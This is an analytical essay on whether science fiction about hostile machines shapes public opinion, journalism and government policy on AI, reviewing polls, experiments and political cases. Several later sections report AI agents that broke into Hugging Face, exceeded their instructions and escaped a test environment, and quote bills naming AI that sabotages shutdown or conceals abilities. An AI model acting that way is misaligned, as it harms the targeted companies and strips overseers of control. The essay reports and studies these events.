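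The public hears from experts who run AI companies as well as from academic researchers. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were all calling for AI development to slow down. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, reports that about half of the people in Politico's poll thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, while 26% called the warnings marketing. Someone who told Politico that the risk was significant may have believed a chief executive's warning on the news. The poll is therefore weak evidence that people get this belief from films, and a different kind of study is needed to tell whether fiction shapes such beliefs at all.

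### How much of the Terminator people expect

The claim that the public expects a Terminator combines several beliefs, and the surveys support some of them better than others. Many people believe that AI could act on its own and do terrible harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a September poll in which most Americans said they worry about AI models acting by themselves to harm people. Given that majority and the third who see a high risk of extinction, these fears are not limited to a few film fans.

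But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This is an important difference from the films, in which the machine is usually the enemy and people are united against it. The public's view is fairly sensible, because criminals already use AI, whereas an AI takeover remains hypothetical.

In the British survey, a quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, which is some evidence that people expect AI to have a robot body. The much lower American figure of 8% does not show that people have stopped picturing robots, because it comes from a different country and a different question. Neither survey included a question about what a dangerous AI would look like.

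The largest gap in these surveys is that none asked people why an AI would want to harm them, although motive is what separates AM from HAL and both of them from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The closest wording is "AI considers humans as a threat", which describes Skynet's motive better than AM's. Someone who fears extinction would answer all three polls the same way whether they imagined a machine that hates us, follows a bad order, needs our resources, or is controlled by a dictator.

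A better survey could first ask people to describe in their own words how AI might come to kill a large number of people, and then show them a list of motives. If they saw the list first, they would be more likely to write about a motive on it, such as revenge.

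## Whether fiction causes those expectations

Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence debate about these weapons. In a passage quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), he wonders whether people would fear the weapons if science fiction "had not primed us with visions of killer robots".

The available studies give little support to the simple claim that watching fictional killer robots makes people afraid of AI. These studies are mostly American, and many are older than ChatGPT. Researchers have mostly studied which stories about intelligent machines exist, and Bode et al. (2024) point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that they know relatively little about whether those stories influence the public. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*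 thought popular culture had polarised opinion about AI and distracted the public from what the technology can do now, but they had no measurements of the public's views to support this.

### How a story could change a belief

Cultivation is the hypothesis that long exposure to media shifts people's beliefs about the world towards what the media show. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s to explain how television violence might make the real world seem more dangerous. Applied to AI, it suggests that decades of films about machines turning on their owners would make such machines seem normal. The original version concerned television as a whole, but later researchers looked at single genres, which suits AI better. Science fiction also includes friendly machines, such as WALL-E and the android Data from *Star Trek*, so cultivation predicts fear only if the hostile machines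 outweigh the friendly ones.

Fiction may also shape expectations through absorption in a story, which psychologists call transportation. Someone caught up in a story argues with it less. A viewer who is frightened for Sarah Connor, the woman the Terminator has come to kill, is unlikely to check whether Skynet's plan makes sense.

A film could shape expectations even among viewers who don't believe it, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. HAL refusing to let Bowman back into the ship is far more memorable than a reward model with its sign reversed.

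The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave propose that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences". According to a summary on Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research, these experiences train us to think slightly differently. Someone who has watched a dozen fictional machines hide their intentions has had something like practice in distrusting machines.

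These ideas lead to different predictions. If cultivation is right, beliefs should change slowly with the total amount people watch. Absorption could change beliefs in a single evening, but only through a gripping story. If the cause is ease of recall, just reminding people of a film should affect their answers, at least for a few minutes.

### Stories treated as data

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that letting fiction shape expectations about AI would be a mistake. In a 2007 essay, he called this mistake "generalization from fictional evidence". People who hear about advanced AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and then reason as though the film were a case from history. Few of them would say they believe the film, but their discussion still starts from its scenario, which is only one of a huge number of possibilities.

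Bayes' rule shows why a story should usually carry no weight as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would turn on people, which is odds of 1 to 9. After reading Ellison's story, the odds should be

new odds = old odds × P(story | AI would turn on people) / P(story | AI would not).

Ellison had no advanced AI to observe in 1967, and he wanted to write something horrifying. He would have been about equally likely to invent AM in either case, so the fraction is close to 1 and the chance should stay at 10%.

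Fiction can still teach people something. Asimov's stories show that a rule that sounds safe can have a loophole, and a reader can check that reasoning without believing in the robots. Yudkowsky's objection applies to readers who treat an invented event as evidence of what will probably happen.

It is also unclear how many people make this mistake. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* reviews research on genetics in popular culture, which found that audiences use fiction selectively and critically. In one study, students drew on magazines, fiction and scientific textbooks, and "found facts in fictions and fictions in facts". Audiences may be just as critical of films about AI, though genetics is taught in school and most adults have never had a lesson on AI.

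### What people report about their own influences

The easiest way to study the question is to ask people. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) asked 121 people in early 2023 how much science fiction had influenced their views of AI. Of these, 113 said it had influenced them at least slightly, but only 16 chose "extremely".

The sample was unusual because the researchers looked for volunteers on Reddit, including in science fiction forums, and then among their own contacts, and 41 of the 121 participants had doctorates. The main problem is that people cannot observe what they would have thought of AI if they had never seen a film about it, and a bigger sample would not solve this. They may overestimate the influence of films because the question suggests it, or underestimate it because they never noticed it.

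A yes answer also doesn't show how fiction influenced someone's view of AI. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus-group study about AI in health care, quotes someone who probably first got the idea of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and saw them as representing AI as "a fantasy world". That could make someone take AI less seriously rather than fear it. In the survey by Santos and colleagues, 59% expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives.

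### Whether science fiction viewers think differently

Researchers can compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with those who don't, rather than asking people to explain themselves. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001* and other films. Only one participant called a doomsday realistic, and that person rejected the film version, expecting instead that an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" would destroy the world by accident, perhaps while trying to optimize a product. This scenario is much closer to Bostrom's paperclip maker than to Skynet.

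The team then surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. About 19% thought AI could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than people who did not.

Beliefs did vary with how realistic people thought screen portrayals of AI were. The paper reports the differences as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger than they are. For example, it says people who found the portrayals realistic were nearly four times more likely to see themselves having an affectionate relationship with an AI, but the shares were 42% and 15%. The table gives shares calculated from the paper's counts.

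| Belief | Among people who think entertainment shows AI realistically | Among people who disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I could have a relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |

The takeover result is weak. The paper gives a p-value of .005, but a standard chi-square test on the printed counts gives about .19. If the two beliefs were unrelated, a gap at least this large would appear by chance roughly one time in five. The published figure may come from a test that also included people with no opinion about realism. Even if the gap is real, someone who already expects a takeover will find *The Terminator* more realistic.

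The difference in optimism is clearer, and it runs against the usual complaint that films make people pessimistic about AI. People who trusted the portrayals were more hopeful, perhaps because they had friendly machines in mind. When asked which images they associated with AI in entertainment, 647 respondents picked helpful robots and 527 picked killer robots.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 Americans in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again that autumn. Both times, they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Unlike a single survey, this let them check whether science fiction viewers had changed their minds more than other people who started with the same opinion.

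They found no overall difference. Viewing was measured on a four-level scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and each step up was associated with a change of 0.02 points (standard error 0.03). The data are compatible with the heaviest viewers ending up between about 0.1 points less favourable and about 0.2 points more favourable than the lightest. This rules out a large average shift over those six months, but not a small one.

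Differences did appear when the researchers considered what else people did. If *n* is how often someone followed technology news and *t* is how often they talked about technology, both from 0 (seldom) to 3 (nearly every day), then the difference in later support for each step of science fiction viewing was

0.02 + 0.06*n* − 0.09*t*.

Among people who followed the news daily but seldom talked about technology, this comes to 0.20 per step, so a daily viewer would be 0.6 points more favourable than someone who rarely watched. Among people who talked about technology daily but ignored the news, it is −0.25 per step, so a daily viewer would be 0.75 points less favourable. Among people who did both daily, a daily viewer would be about 0.2 points less favourable.

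Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was more often positive than negative in 2020, led fans to dismiss the menacing machines as exaggerated, while people dwelt on those machines in conversation because they are more fun to talk about. The researchers did not observe the conversations, so this explanation is a guess. The three statistical interactions they tested explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in support.

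The same study can be used to test ease of recall. In the first interview, people named the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI, and 11% mentioned science fiction. Frequent viewers were more likely to do so, and the odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 with each step up in viewing. But frequent viewers were no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control, and people who mentioned a fictional AI were no more opposed to the technology than others. Films seem to have given people examples of AI without changing their opinion of it. However, many answers were only a word or two, and someone who wrote just "Terminator" may well have meant it as a warning.

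In *Optimus Primed* (2020), Jaime Banks found a partly similar result for robots. The robot characters people could recall had little association with their ideas of what real robots are, but people's sympathy for those characters was linked to how they judged a real robot.

Viewers sometimes favour a technology that fiction has made look horrifying. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man's uploaded mind is repeatedly electrocuted, a torment like those AM inflicts. Yet in a February 2024 survey of 1,015 Americans, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing technology to upload minds. Each one-step increase in viewing was associated with 0.31 points more support on a five-point scale. For terraforming, which means making another planet habitable, the figure was 0.16, and how immersed viewers felt accounted for most of the link. This fits the idea of absorption,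 but a love of space travel would also explain both the immersion and the wish to settle Mars.

Neither this survey nor the one by Brewer and colleagues found that total viewing, regardless of programme, predicted support for the technologies. This counts against the original version of cultivation theory, at least for these attitudes.

### Why people choose these films

Comparing viewers with non-viewers can mislead because people choose which films they watch. Someone who likes technology may watch science fiction for the gadgets and also support AI. Someone already worried about AI may choose *M3GAN* because it is about that worry, or avoid it for the same reason.

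An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 of 100 people like technology, 50 don't, and films have no effect on any of them. Of those who like technology, 60% watch science fiction and 80% support AI. Of the others, 20% watch science fiction and 40% support AI.

| | Like technology | Don't like technology | Total | Support AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch science fiction | 30 | 10 | 40 | 24 + 4 = 28 (70%) |
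| Don't watch | 20 | 40 | 60 | 16 + 16 = 32 (53%) |

A survey would find viewers 17 points more favourable to AI, and a careless reader would conclude that science fiction wins people over.

Now suppose the films do frighten people and lower support for AI by 10 percentage points in both groups of viewers. Support among viewers falls to 21 + 3 = 24 out of 40, or 60%. Viewers are still more favourable than non-viewers, even though the films have lowered their support. The favourable attitudes of science fiction fans are therefore poor evidence that frightening films don't reduce support for AI.

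Researchers try to correct for this by comparing people of similar age, education and politics. Brewer and colleagues also accounted for each person's earlier opinion of AI, which removes much of the problem but not all of it, because people who enjoy technology might have warmed to AI during 2020 whatever they watched.

### Experiments with labels, reminders and films

Random assignment solves the problem that people choose what they watch. If chance decides who sees a film or a phrase, people who already liked technology should be spread evenly between the groups, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from what they saw.

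Most of the relevant experiments concern weapons. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of borrowing from films to scare the public. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter varied the wording in a survey of 1,000 Americans and found that the label made no significant difference. She concluded that people find the weapons themselves frightening.

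Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested fiction more directly, in an experiment they described in Good Authority and published in 2018. They asked another 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in mind, and half answered afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect overall.

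Only the most devoted fans, who had seen many of the science fiction titles, opposed the weapons more, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Nobody assigned people to be fans, so their greater opposition could reflect who they were before they saw the films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to receive it. But it comes from a small part of the sample, after a null result for the whole. Researchers who check ten groups for an effect that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one false positive. Fans are an obvious group to examine, which makes a false positive less likely here, but another team would need to repeat the result.

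Science fiction fans in this experiment were more hostile to autonomous weapons, but those in the study by Brewer and colleagues were no more hostile to AI. The results may differ simply because the studies asked about different things. An autonomous weapon closely resembles the Terminator, while "artificial intelligence" could just as easily make people think of a helpful robot.

Public opinion about these weapons can change when people learn something they consider relevant. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. Fixed opinions alone therefore don't explain the null results for the label.

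The effect of pictures of fictional villains seems to depend on the text around them. Brewer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants read about AI as either a source of progress or a danger, and saw images of friendly helper robots or menacing machines such as Skynet and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. Support for AI was highest when a hopeful text came with friendly robots and lowest when a frightening text came with menacing ones. Participants may have used the text to judge how seriously to take the picture. In a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev also tested hopeful and frightening news about AI and found almost no effect on opinions, though participants' comments drew on killer robots from entertainment.

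Showing people a whole film is a better test of absorption, and it need not frighten them. In one experiment, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. The researchers argue that science fiction can give meaning to new technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. This is almost the opposite of Asimov's "Frankenstein complex", although a film about a murderous robot might have had a different effect.

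The most recent experiment is a useful comparison, although it did not use fiction. Critics often complain that writers describe AI as though it were a person, which stories about HAL and AM would encourage. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes readers' views. Between January and May 2026, they had Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. For example, one version discussed how language models "think", while the other described the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, including some about humans losing control, and 815 people passed a reading test.

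The human-like language made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, so they could report evidence that the effect was negligible, rather than just a failure to find one. The 97 people who read the warnings did change their views substantially and began to describe AI in more human terms. This shift in language suggests that fear of AI could lead people to personify it, whereas critics usually worry about the reverse.

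The warnings show that a single reading session can change what people say about AI. But the warnings were explicit arguments from published articles, and films are not usually meant as predictions. People who have just read three alarming articles may also guess what the researchers expect of them.

### What these studies would miss

No participants in these experiments watched a full film about a hostile machine and then estimated how likely a real takeover was. Like the opinion polls, the experiments also didn't measure beliefs about an AI's motives, so they couldn't detect whether films convinced people that a dangerous AI would be angry without making them more afraid of AI.

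An influence on everyone would be even harder to detect. Suppose that *The Terminator* and its imitators raised the average American's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 30%, including among people who know the films only from jokes and posters. Viewers today would then be no more fearful than non-viewers, and reminding people of the films again would change their estimates little. Researchers would report null results, just as they would if the films had had no effect.

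Telling these cases apart would require a population that had never heard of killer robots but was otherwise similar, and there may be no such population left. Countries with different traditions of robot stories also differ in their politics, economies and experience of technology, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the stories. No survey can sample the world Scharre asks about, in which James Cameron never made the films.

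The age of the studies is also a problem. Fiction should influence people most when they have no other source of information. When Nader and colleagues ran their survey in 2020, only 36% of respondents used a digital assistant at least weekly, and ChatGPT did not yet exist. People who now use a chatbot every day can judge it from experience, so films may influence their views of it less. But they learn little from this about how a far more capable system would behave, so fiction could still shape their expectations of future AI.

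News about AI has also changed. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of the stories in their 2020 sample presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. If they are right that hopeful news helped fans dismiss the villains, reports of agents breaking into Hugging Face could have the opposite effect, and the fans who follow the news most closely may now be the most worried.

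## Fictional AI in journalism and government

The effects of films on private opinion are hard to detect with surveys. Newspapers and politicians refer to fictional AI characters publicly, so it is easier to see who uses them and for what purpose.

### The Terminator as a stock picture

Emilia Javorsky is a director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute began talking to reporters, "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She thinks the film leaves people imagining a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", when actual AI systems have no malevolence.

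"Every" is probably an exaggeration, but the Royal Society's 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* gives a similar account of the British press. It calls the Terminator "the image of choice" for many print and online outlets discussing AI safety. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote the report with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, after four workshops with more than 150 experts. The report attributes the choice mostly to outlets' need for advertising income, which favours familiar, sensational pictures, and to deadlines, which lead journalists to use the usual stock images. If that is right, readers can infer little about a writer's beliefs from a Terminator at the top of an article.

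The report argues that such portrayals do harm. False fears can draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a good story. They can also put people off useful technology and lead to bad regulation, because politicians may believe a story themselves or respond to voters who do. Governments might then stifle a harmless industry or spend years on rules for something that never needed any. The report also warns that exaggerated hopes can attract research money to a fashionable field and damage public confidence when the results disappoint.

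All this is plausible, but it comes from workshop discussions, and the report doesn't identify an AI law that a film made worse. The report also includes contrary evidence from a case study, in which some participants who had worked on nuclear power thought public fear had been partly helpful because it made engineers take safety seriously from an early stage.

The argument also depends on knowing which fears are false. In 2018 the report could describe much of what AI stories focus on as a tiny part of current research or "decades if not centuries away". That description still holds for humanoid assassins, but it looks much less reliable for software that escapes its makers' test environment and attacks another company. The Royal Society's web page for the project, *AI narratives*, now carries a notice that it may not represent the latest thinking.

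The Future of Life Institute has tried to supply better stories by helping to set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. The winning entry took place in a town where AI serves every resident equally, but its plot still centered on a murder. The Royal Society's report had already noted that a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

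*WarGames* (1983) is the best-known example of a film influencing a president. In it, a teenager uses his home computer to break into the network of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and starts what he thinks is a game. The military computer nearly launches a real nuclear war before it learns that nobody can win one.

The journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* is the main source for what happened next. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. Four days later, in MEL Magazine's retelling, he put down his index cards at a White House meeting and described the plot to officials and congressmen, some of whom were trying not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something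 like this could really happen.

Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". According to an article by Kaplan that Strategic Study India (2016) reposted, the question set off a series of memos and studies across the government. Fifteen months later, in September 1984, these led to NSDD-145, a classified directive on securing the government's computers and telecommunications.

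New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. MEL Magazine, perhaps jokingly, thanks the film's star for the absence of accidental nuclear wars. All three retellings draw on Kaplan's book, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm his account. But the account is specific, and each step leads to the next. The film very probably prompted Reagan's question, which prompted the review.

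The military can't have first learned of the problem from the film, though. Vessey could hardly have given so definite an answer within a week unless people under him were already worried. "Hastened" therefore describes the film's role better than "caused". Someone would probably have raised the matter eventually, perhaps after a serious break-in.

The directive also addressed only half of the plot, the hacking, although it is the most famous case of an AI film changing policy. Reagan asked whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers, not whether a computer should control missiles. NSDD-145's full title is "National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security", according to the Modern War Institute at West Point's summary of a talk by Kaplan. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*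 reports that members of Congress watched clips of the film at hearings on computer security. It links the episode to the later Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is also aimed at people who break into computers.

Reagan's use of the film was reasonable, including by Yudkowsky's standard. He asked someone who could find out whether such a break-in was possible, rather than treating the plot as evidence that one was likely.

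### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The second case resembles the first except in the order of events. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. An Associated Press report that day, carried by Fortune (2023), said he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. In the film's opening minutes, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

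Reed was making a light remark, and the words "already" and "more" imply that Biden was worried before he saw the film. Press coverage soon exaggerated it. Two days after the signing, Fortune wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. An entertainment site's article, *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI*, dropped "helped" and said the film inspired the order. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible* traced the start of his interest to the film. All three quote the same sentence from Reed, but they don't agree on the lesson. Fortune describes a sentient machine that goes rogue, while the entertainment site says Biden worried about what "bad actors" might do with AI.

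Work on AI policy had started before the film reached cinemas in July. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes Reed inviting outside experts to the White House in the spring of 2023, when he was already in charge of developing the administration's AI strategy. According to the Associated Press report, Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more, and Biden questioned technology executives and campaigners several times.

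The film therefore can't have started the process. It might have hastened it, but Reed's remark doesn't connect the film with any decision, deadline or clause of the order. A general made enquiries because of a film Reagan had seen, but nobody has reported anything comparable for Biden. On this evidence, the film only illustrated a decision already under way and gave reporters a more interesting opening than the two Cabinet meetings.

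### Terminators in military debate

Defence officials also use films to explain what worries them. Reynolds (2023) gives several American examples in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum". He wondered what would happen when AI guided a machine that could kill, and how anyone would know what was in its mind. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines make decisions faster, even bad ones.

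Selva used *The Terminator* roughly as its makers did, to express unease about handing killing over to machines. Work's question, however, may lead a government to conclude that it needs Terminators because a rival might build them, and Reynolds worries that such talk encourages a race. That conclusion sits oddly with the film's warning, and it is close to the reasoning of the three frightened governments that build AM.

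A third official, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, used "science fiction" to mean "unbelievable". He told Congress that people who hadn't tried AI regarded it as science fiction, and that the armed forces had to persuade them it was real.

Reynolds' main objection is that Terminators distract from the duller ways AI is already changing war, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting targets. For example, the Israeli system Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants, according to the Associated Press article *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026). The Israeli military says its analysts examine targets independently.

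A calculation with invented figures shows how such a list could go wrong. Suppose 2,000 people in a population of 100,000 are militants, and a system flags 90% of the militants and 5% of everyone else. It flags 1,800 militants and 4,900 other people, so about 73% of the people on the list are not militants. A hurried officer who hears that the system "catches 90% of militants" may approve the whole list. A ban on autonomous weapons like the Terminator would not prevent this harm, because a person still makes the decision.

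Headline writers apply the Terminator comparison loosely to military AI. Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* answers "yes" and points to drones in Ukraine and targeting programs in Gaza. In March 2026, New York Magazine ran an interview that CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists as *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* Part of it concerned a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over mass surveillance, a subject the original film hardly covers.

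Reynolds shows how officials talk, which is weaker evidence than showing that a film changed what they bought or banned. He also accepts that fiction can help military planners imagine situations they would otherwise overlook.

Reynolds notes that campaigners against autonomous weapons have also used fiction. In experiments by Carpenter and Young, however, the label "killer robots" made no significant difference to public opinion. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise people's faces and kill them. The drones have no will of their own and hunt whomever their unseen owners choose. The film is still frightening, but it depicts misuse, which is much closer to what the campaigners fear than a malevolent machine is.

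### "Skynet Day" and the word "rogue"

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and comparisons with films followed within days. Kellman and Bahr called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July, although they quote nobody who used it. The date does not match *Terminator 2*, in which Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 on an August morning and starts a nuclear war. The real attack had ended more than a week before 22 July, and most people learned of it from a company statement.

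Their article also compares the agents to HAL reading lips and to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* that work out how to open a door. The velociraptors are the better comparison, because the agents surprised people with an ability, and the comparison doesn't require attributing a grudge to them. Kellman and Bahr then tell readers that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". A caption distributed with the story, AP's *Skynet Day* (2026), justifies the theme on the grounds that popular culture influences how people think, but the evidence for this is weaker than the caption suggests.

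Politicians who wanted new rules mostly used the word "rogue" instead. Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill two days after the disclosure and said that people should be able to turn AI off when it "goes rogue". The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to his announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal's press release, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), says in its title that the agents "went rogue". Senator Josh Hawley asked about "AI models going rogue" when he opened an investigation, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

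"Rogue" suits a politician because it sounds alarming without relying on a film reference. The word, which people also apply to traders and elephants, implies that something has escaped control or broken the rules but doesn't specify a motive. Headline writers have also used it, as in The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Escapes Human Control Just Like We Feared*.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disputed what the word implied. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". He was speaking in July, before detailed reports showed that the agents had knowingly gone beyond their instructions. His practical objection is stronger. He doubted that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and feared that companies would do only the legal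 minimum.

The word "rogue" could also help a company escape blame, since an employer may disown a rogue employee. Hawley used the word but still blamed the company. In his letter to OpenAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he called it reckless to have let the agents continue after the company learned of their behaviour. On 30 September he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where he argued for ordinary legal liability: "if you break it, you pay for it". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the remark and a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to pause advanced AI development, complained that the technology was less regulated than the average food truck. These comparisons are less dramatic than Skynet, but they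 direct attention to the company, which a court or an inspector can hold to account.

### Mockery, denial and the two complaints

Opponents of regulation found the Terminator films more useful. A Townhall column reprinted as WCBM's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) said that Lieu's bill would let the government act if AI "turns into Skynet", though it called this a bit of an exaggeration. It added, as a joke, that officials could also use the kill switch if an AI began sending robots through time to assassinate the films' hero, John Connor. But the conditions it lists are serious, and include an AI that pursues unintended goals, sabotages a shutdown command, conceals its abilities, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Researchers would recognise the first two as misalignment and the beginnings of loss of control.

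President Donald Trump took the same position more forcefully. In mid-September he called a technology conference in Los Angeles, where Nvidia's chief executive put him on speakerphone, and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) reports the call, and its conservative writer objects that calling the warnings a hoax is "not helpful". A week later Trump again insisted that robots would not attack people, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

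HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* points out that he was answering a scene like one from *The Terminator*, while the warnings that provoked him were mainly about other dangers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about AI taking control of the internet, or about a country or small group using it to gain unfair power. It is much easier to promise that no robots will march than that no agent will misuse a stolen password, particularly when hundreds of agents had recently done so.

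This is the complaint that film imagery makes real warnings easy to dismiss, and some people who give warnings seem aware of it. Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer alarmed by the break-in, insisted that it was "not about sci-fi, superintelligence, and monsters", apparently because he thought people wouldn't listen unless he first ruled those out. The Western Journal's *Concerns Mount as Powerful AI Model Commits Autonomous Hack* quotes him as fearing above all that criminals and hostile states would obtain the same tools.

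But the films may only have given Trump a convenient target. PJ Media notes that he grouped the warnings with climate change and his own impeachments, and he didn't need a film villain to reject either of those. He would probably have found another reason to call the warnings a hoax if *The Terminator* had never existed.

The opposite complaint is that the imagery inflates fear. Golding's report for the Spanish edition of The Independent, *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, quotes an angry social media user who said that *Terminator* had become a documentary series. Vishal Misra, a computing dean at Columbia University, told Golding that some claims about extinction were exaggerated and that people were concentrating on the wrong problem. The Royal Society raised a similar worry in 2018. But one post can't show that a film made anyone more afraid. The user was replying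 to Trump's dismissal of the danger and had just read weeks of news about real incidents.

Both complaints could be true of different people, which would make either effect hard to detect. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 think the government should regulate advanced AI. All 100 read a warning illustrated with a Terminator. It frightens ten doubters into supporting regulation, and strikes ten supporters as so silly that they change their minds. An opinion poll would still show 50 supporters, although a fifth of the group had switched sides for bad reasons.

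An editor could test both complaints with a simple trial. Half the readers of an article on the Hugging Face break-in would see a metal skull with red eyes, and the other half would see a page of the agents' messages to one another. Both groups would then say how worried they were and how much they believed the article. If the skull raised worry and lowered belief, both complaints would be right.

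## How researchers use and reject the comparison with fiction

AI researchers complain about the *Terminator* films at least as often as politicians invoke them. Yet several early writers on the dangers of very capable machines read science fiction, advised film-makers or published novels.

### Advisers, novelists and theorists

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than they could, and each new machine could then build a better one. People would never need to invent anything else, provided the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point about control, and added that it is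 "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

Stanley Kubrick then consulted Good about supercomputers for *2001*, because of papers like this one. His main adviser on AI was Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field. In Web of Stories' 2011 interview *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky recalls that Kubrick first asked him about computer graphics, but eventually had animators draw the flickering displays by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be good, but he doubted they would understand what they were saying very well. Kubrick followed only the first part of this answer, since HAL understands everything, including what the astronauts say behind glass.

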